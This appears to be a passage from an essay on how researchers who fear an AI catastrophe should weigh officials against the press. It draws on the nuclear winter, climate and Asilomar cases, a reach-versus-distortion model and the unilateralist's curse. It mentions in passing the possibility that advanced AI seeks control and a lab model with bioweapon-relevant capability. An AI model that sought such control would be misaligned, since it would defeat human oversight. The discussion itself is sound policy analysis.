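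Critics often stop quoting him there. *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (Curry, 2011) shows that his next sentence was "I hope that means being both." The economist Julian Simon used a partial quotation to accuse him of advocating exaggeration. Schneider replied in APS News, the American Physical Society's newsletter, that he had been criticising soundbites. He explained that nobody gets enough airtime to cover every caveat, which honesty requires, or to present every plausible threat, which he thought speakers had to do to be effective.

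Simon had some excuse for his reading, because Schneider had said that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios", which can sound like advice. But in his full answer, Schneider rejected choosing effectiveness over honesty. He later recommended using metaphors that convey both the danger and the uncertainty, and backing up short statements with longer articles and books that contain the caveats. This is sensible, but it depends on people reading the longer versions.

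### Balance in climate reporting

Newspapers often weakened climate scientists' warnings through false balance. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural causes alone explained it.

According to Smithsonian magazine, scientists who supported Reagan's missile shield founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, during the fight over nuclear winter. The institute pressed news organisations to "balance" articles critical of the shield, then used the same tactic on climate change.

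It is less clear how much the balanced articles misled readers. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a blog post, notes that American surveys repeatedly found that the public accepted the science anyway. A later post on the same blog, *Boykoff revisited* (2008), agrees that false balance was a problem but argues that the study confused what scientists had found with what governments should do. Reporters can fairly quote both sides on a carbon tax even when only one side is right about global warming. The same distinction applies to a ban on superintelligence, except that experts also disagree about the danger.

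### Do scientists usually understate?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate their predictions rather than exaggerate them. They compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several effects of warming. Sea level, for example, had risen faster than the IPCC projected. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

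Sagan had made a similar argument in *Parade*. One of his examples was an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which had about twice the expected yield and dropped radioactive fallout on an inhabited atoll more than 200 kilometres away. He concluded that unknown effects of nuclear war would probably make things worse than his team had calculated. Most later results, however, showed less cooling than the team had predicted.

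The climate evidence doesn't show that scientists understate every danger. Global temperature, for example, has risen roughly as the IPCC projected. The panel also writes by committee and governments approve its summaries, which favours cautious wording. A scientist who goes to the press alone isn't held to that process and may be among the most worried in the field. The tendency Brysse and colleagues describe is therefore a reason to doubt that experts always exaggerate, but not a reason to raise Hubinger's "above 10%".

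### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a telephone call in June 1971 in which Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, challenged a plan by Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford to combine DNA from a monkey virus with bacterial genes. The combined DNA might have ended up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists, then postponed the risky part of the experiment.

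Three years later, in July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists released a letter at a press conference and published it in *Science*. The letter asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in a cell.

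About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide when and how the work could restart. The organisers invited 16 journalists, who agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. They could record the sessions for their own use but not broadcast the tapes. The agreement gave them more than three days to learn the subject, whereas Mediaite covered Coxon's thread by the next morning. It also kept the scientists' furious arguments out of the news until there was a result to report. Fredrickson describes the coverage as generally admiring.

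The scientists voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted their statement as interim rules, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. By 1977, further study suggested that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. None of the feared accidents had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote, but that doesn't show the pause was a mistake, because in 1974 nobody knew how likely such accidents were.

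Good press coverage didn't prevent a backlash. For about five years, scientists and their opponents fought over the research in Congress, the courts and town meetings. Fredrickson led the NIH for most of that time, so he isn't neutral, but his history includes the critics' case. Science for the People, an activist group that included biologists, had sent the meeting a letter arguing that researchers couldn't regulate themselves without public participation. The organisers held no formal discussion of it. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, complained that few participants had ever handled dangerous germs.

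The meeting also had no control over secret research. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet delegates hid their links to their country's biological weapons programme. An AI pause that relied on labs' assurances would have the same weakness.

### How the cases compare

| | Nuclear winter | Climate change | Recombinant DNA |
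|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | over 10 million copies of *Parade*, then front pages | front pages after a Senate hearing | a press conference, then 16 reporters at Asilomar |
| Accuracy | severe cooling still plausible, first figures probably too extreme | right about the trend and cause, too high on the rate | feared accidents had not happened by 1991 |
| Cost to the speakers | years of personal attacks | criticism from colleagues, edited testimony | delayed research, political fights |
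| Result | hearings and studies, no proven change in nuclear policy | part of the pressure for a weak treaty | safety rules within a day |

The biologists had the smallest audience at first and got the fastest result, but they also asked for the change that was easiest to make. They could stop their own experiments, and the NIH could attach rules to its grants. Sagan wanted two superpowers to give up most of their nuclear weapons, and Hansen's warning implied changing how the world produces energy. How hard each change was to make explains the results at least as well as where the scientists chose to announce their warnings.

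Three chosen cases can't establish a rule, and people still discuss these warnings because they attracted attention. A fair test would also include warnings that journalists ignored and warnings that proved baseless, and it would count failures as carefully as successes.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Sagan's team published its method, so other scientists could build better models and show where the team had gone wrong, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI consists of test results that labs keep private. Sagan and Berg also worked for universities and Hansen for the government, so none of them had an employer whose share price depended on the technology. But a government can put pressure on a scientist too, as it did when it edited Hansen's testimony.

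The biggest difference is that AI researchers have no agreed model of the risk. Nuclear winter scientists agree on a chain of steps from bombs to fires, smoke, cooling and reduced harvests, so they can trace much of their dispute to how high the smoke rises. The biologists could test whether their bacteria survived in the human gut, and British researchers did so by having people swallow some. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether an advanced AI would seek control at all, and they have not agreed on an experiment that would settle the question.

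## How should a researcher weigh reach against distortion?

A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe has to decide whom to tell while experts still disagree about the danger. Writers on this choice recommend starting with officials or the press, or going to one and then the other. Most are discussing what the law should protect or how campaign groups should behave, so their advice applies only indirectly to a worried employee.

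### Officials first

Officials can examine evidence that a researcher can't safely publish. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which predates SB 53, imagines a lab that releases a model even though its tests show that the model can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. An official can read the full test results and question the lab about them, while a newspaper has to choose between a vague story and one that might help a terrorist. LawAI warns that a law protecting every public disclosure could endanger the public for this reason. It suggests that if labs fear for their trade secrets, the law could protect only reports to a government office that can keep the information secure.

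In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that American law protect employees who go to their managers, regulators, the police or members of Congress. They leave out disclosure to the public only because protecting it would be unprecedented in the United States, and they accept that international best practice protects it when a danger is urgent or grave. They also say that officials who receive reports need technical expertise and the power to act, and American officials often lack both.

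Private persuasion can work on politicians. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. The team talked about extinction, which is the wrong way to win over the general public, according to the post. Unlike someone reading a headline, a politician in a meeting can ask what a probability means or what it depends on. But backing a measure in public is much easier for a politician than passing a law.

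In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that appealing to the public could do more harm than good. A popular movement needs very simple claims and a fixed demand, while the policies that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology. Leicht's example is a movement to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, which would soon have been stuck with an unworkable demand. People with more popular grievances could also take over the movement, and opponents could use its worst excesses to discredit careful experts.

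Leicht was writing about organised campaigns, not single resignations. Leicht also credited public opinion with one of the field's few recent victories. The Senate rejected a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws partly because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. So even on Leicht's account, officials pay attention to what voters think, and voters mostly learn about AI from the media.

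### The press first

Few people advise researchers in print to ignore officials altogether, but Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to recommending that they address the public instead. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and take the subject less seriously.

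In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that people who substitute a milder concern, such as deepfakes, seem either confused or dishonest. He reports that direct talk about superintelligence gets a far better reception, including from elected officials. This is his impression, and politicians who agree to meet him may be more receptive than most. His advice is also more about being candid than about whom to address, so a researcher could follow it in a private briefing.

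A stronger reason to go to the press is that employers control the internal routes. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* complains that its signatories could voice their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, imagines how an internal channel could fail: a whistleblower phone line goes to a single board member, who can tell which employee is calling and can bury anything embarrassing.

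Officials may also do little until the public is watching. On 10 September, Rozen reported for Reuters that American lawmakers, including some who seldom took a forceful part in debates about AI, had reacted more broadly to Coxon than to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. The same day, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill because of the resignation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the bill as "motivated largely" by the resignation.

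This is the best evidence that Coxon's publicity moved officials, but the accounts of a few unnamed people can't establish why three senators acted. The Hugging Face hack had already given Congress a reason to legislate, and Senator Josh Hawley was planning to investigate the hack. OpenAI was also urging congressional offices to pass safety rules.

The link between press coverage and official action was clearer in an earlier case. In August 2025, journalists reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns from inside AI companies. Journalists could quote the document, and officials could object to a specific practice.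 Coxon's thread offered no document to quote and no specific practice to object to. It had over 150 million views by 10 September, but Forlini thought it more likely to create anxiety than change.

Talking to a journalist anonymously may not be safe either. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email. The team reportedly used it to compare leaked news stories with internal documents and work out which employees could have seen the information.

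### One after the other

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter accepted that employees should first use the anonymous process they were asking for, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to tell the public. Saunders gives the example of an employee called Eve, who reports a concern and waits the 30 days her company allows for a reply. When she hears nothing, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible. In his bad example, Eve skips the process and posts a "Twitter rant" that gives away intellectual property. Coxon also posted on Twitter, but he gave away no company secrets.

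Many whistleblowers already follow roughly this order. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of award winners in the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisations. AIWI found the same order in six well-known technology cases. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned and spoke publicly. Google later ended the project.

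In all six cases, AIWI found some change at the company. This doesn't show how often disclosure leads to change, because AIWI chose the six from more than 70 cases, and a disclosure that changed nothing is less likely to become well known. AIWI also identified 16 recent cases in which insiders took their concerns to journalists anonymously. It reports that internal channels in every case were missing, inadequate or part of the problem.

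Computer security has a well-established version of the sequence. As *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains, researchers who discover a software flaw tend to publish it, but usually warn the vendor first so that it can write a patch. The paper cautions against copying this practice in AI, on the grounds that openness probably does less for security there. The practice is also hard to apply to a warning like Coxon's, which concerns a race between companies and not a flaw that a vendor could fix.

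Publicity can also come first and lead to a meeting with officials, who can then hear the researcher's full argument. Saunders signed the public letter in June 2024, and Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists him as a witness before a Senate subcommittee that September. Soares co-wrote a bestselling book about extinction, and Rep. Sherman's office cites the book in its *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* announcement and says that Soares was consulted on the bill.

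The sequence depends on what counts as an adequate process. A researcher whose test results show a lab breaking the law can go to officials, and has good reasons to go to them first. But one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, though lawfully, may wait 30 days or a year and still find no official with the power to respond. Under the letter's standard, that researcher may go public now.

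### A model of reach and distortion

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are guesses. The value of a warning is

r × [f × b − (1 − f) × c]

where:

- r is the number of people who hear the warning
- f is the share of them who take away the right claim
- b is the benefit from each person who takes away the right claim
- c is the harm from each person who takes away a wrong one

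The part in square brackets is the average value per person. It is positive only if f × b is greater than (1 − f) × c, or equivalently, if f is greater than c/(b + c). If f is below that threshold, a larger audience makes things worse.

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5, so that a mistaken person does half as much harm as a well-informed person does good. The threshold is then 0.5/1.5, or one third. If 60% of the audience understand the warning, the average net benefit per person is 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4. If only 20% understand it, the average is 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.5) = −0.2, which is a net harm.

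An official who understands a warning can do far more good than an ordinary reader, and one who misunderstands it can do far more harm. The table compares 10 million members of the public with 50 officials.

| Audience | r | f | b | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, accurate coverage | 10 million | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | +4 million |
| Public, distorted coverage | 10 million | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 million |
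| Officials with power to act | 50 | 0.9 | 100,000 | 50,000 | +4.25 million |
| Officials without it | 50 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 | +42,500 |

With these numbers, briefing 50 powerful officials is worth slightly more than informing 10 million people accurately, and much more than misinforming them. But the result depends on the officials' power. The two audiences are equally valuable if one well-informed official is worth about 94,000 well-informed members of the public. That may be reasonable for a regulator who can stop a release, but not for an official with no power over the danger.

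### What the model leaves out

The model treats r and f as independent, but frightening versions of a story often spread further than careful ones. Suppose an accurate article reaches 10 million people, 60% of whom understand it. An alarming headline then takes the story to another 20 million, of whom only 30% understand it. Across all 30 million, f is 40%, still above the threshold of one third. Yet the total value falls from 4 million to 3 million, because reaching the additional readers did more harm than good. A researcher deciding whether to give another interview should therefore consider what its new viewers are likely to take away, not how well the audience has understood the warning so far.

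A researcher can't choose how far a warning will spread. In Fortune (2026), Lichtenberg points out that Hinton had no public backlash to build on when he left Google in 2023. Opposition to data centres became a majority view only in February and March 2026, according to three organisations that track it. Coxon benefited from a public mood he hadn't created. Anyone who posts a warning should therefore choose words they would be happy for 100 million people to read.

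Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Hearing "will" instead of "could" might do no harm, since someone who makes that mistake may still support a sensible safety law. At the other extreme, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of experts warning the public before they had given anxious people a political outlet. One attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, but rare and serious harms can change the result. If one mistaken person in a million did a million units of harm, the average c would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and the threshold from one third to 60%, and the accurate coverage in the table would be worth nothing.

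Exaggeration can also use up trust that a researcher needs later. Suppose a researcher expects to give two warnings, each worth 4 million if people believe it. If dropping the hedges from the first makes people ignore the second, the first would have to be worth more than 8 million for that to be the better choice. People may also trust other researchers less, as Leicht feared.

Finally, the model gives silence a value of zero, which is too high if the public is already misinformed. If Coxon was right that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, and every employee had stayed quiet, the public would have kept believing the calmer version. Silence also delays any warning, and even a perfectly accurate one is useless if it comes too late.

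### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how a group of well-meaning researchers can still reveal too much. Suppose five people know about a dangerous capability, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides separately, and some judge publishing more favorably than they should. Any one of them can publish alone, so the most enthusiastic person in effect decides for everyone.

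In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of publishing, V, plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. If V is negative, the chance that one person wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N people does is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, one person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is 58% in a group of five and 97% in a group of 20. Colleagues at a lab share evidence and arguments, so their errors overlap and the real chances for a group are probably lower.

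One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. By this account, that set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Warnings about AI could have a similar effect if they persuade a government that it must build superintelligence before its rivals do.

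Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The simplest is to share information and reasoning with the other people who could act. If that is impossible, each person can assume that they are the most enthusiastic member of the group and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. A third remedy is to defer to the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. Someone who can't safely consult colleagues can imagine how they would vote.

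The obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the case is awkward for them, and suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. This matters a lot for AI, because a lab's employees might vote to keep a danger quiet, but the people it could kill would probably want to know about it.

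*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already stop most people from acting alone. These pressures are strong at AI labs. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in shares. Foreign employees can lose their visas along with their jobs. A commenter on the post also noted that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good. When colleagues have this much to lose, their silence is poor evidence that they think a warning would do harm.

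*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the unilateralist's curse doesn't automatically affect every group, which fits the finding that people can reduce it by allowing for the chance that they are wrong. Another commenter on the earlier post offered a good rule for doing this: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

The curse is most serious when a disclosure can't be undone, as with instructions for getting a model to design a weapon. It applies less to Coxon, who revealed no secrets and repeated an argument that others had made for years. But he described what "the people building AI" believe, speaking for thousands of colleagues who had no say in the wording. The phrase "many of the people I worked with" would have attributed the belief to fewer of them.

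### How to keep the claim intact

Putting the essential hedges in the main sentence has the best evidence, which comes from the health press releases that Adams and colleagues studied, and it takes almost no effort. A researcher could write, "I think there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if companies build superintelligence before they can control it." This sentence includes who holds the belief, the probability, the date, the kind of system and the condition.

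A journalist can still cut the condition from the end, as Semafor did with Christiano's. The researcher can prevent this by giving the overall probability instead. If the researcher gives the condition a 50% chance of coming true and sees no other route to extinction, an editor can put "10% chance by 2036" in a headline without misstating the estimate. Readers who see only that figure won't learn that the danger depends on what companies choose to do, so the next sentence should tell them.

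Publishing the full text before giving interviews lets anyone check a report against the original. It also avoids the problem Sagan had when *Parade* described nuclear winter weeks before *Science* published the calculations. But this limits distortion and doesn't prevent it. Mediaite printed Coxon's "could" under a headline that said "Will", and a full text mostly helps careful readers and later reporters.

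A specialist reporter may do better than a general news desk. Three days after the thread, Hall (2026) covered Coxon and Hubinger for *Scientific American* in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. The article kept Hubinger's figure and time limit and attributed the estimate to him. It also quoted Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who thought that the incidents so far had generally been security failures and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. Readers therefore got a substantive disagreement instead of an argument about Coxon's career. This is only one example, though, and a specialist is also more likely to find a weakness in the warning.

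Correcting errors quickly has some experimental support. But the chain experiment by Jagiello and Hills suggests that a correction may fix the facts without reducing the fear. A correction can also create a new error, as when Mediaite misread Hubinger's follow-up post. Hubinger might have avoided this by repeating his ten-year estimate in the sentence about present models: "The risk from present models is low, but I still put the risk over the next decade above 10%."

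The evidence for joint statements is mixed. Visible agreement should persuade people who trust experts, but the July letter got much less attention than Coxon did. A large group may also agree only on something vague. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member can block a decision, and a letter that needs everyone's approval lets the most cautious signatory veto any number in it. A smaller group that agrees on a probability and a date may produce a more informative statement.

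Researchers can also make a warning easier for other people to repeat accurately. *You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* advises experts to avoid arguments that others can't repeat. As a rule of thumb, the post also suggests that they keep unrelated partisan opinions off the accounts where they discuss AI, because people on the other political side will otherwise dismiss the expert, and perhaps the whole subject. This advice has become more relevant since American liberals and conservatives began to differ over extinction risk.

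Briefing officials before going public may improve what politicians tell a newspaper, though it won't change what the newspaper prints. Many of those who commented quickly on Coxon's thread had probably read only the coverage. A meeting the week before would have given them time to ask about the conditions and request evidence. Privacy may also help. When Senator Sanders arranged a closed briefing for his colleagues with Hinton and other researchers, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* observed that it removed some of the pressure to perform for cameras. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't show how large it would be. The main risk is that an official tells the company, which can then prepare its reply or start looking for the source.
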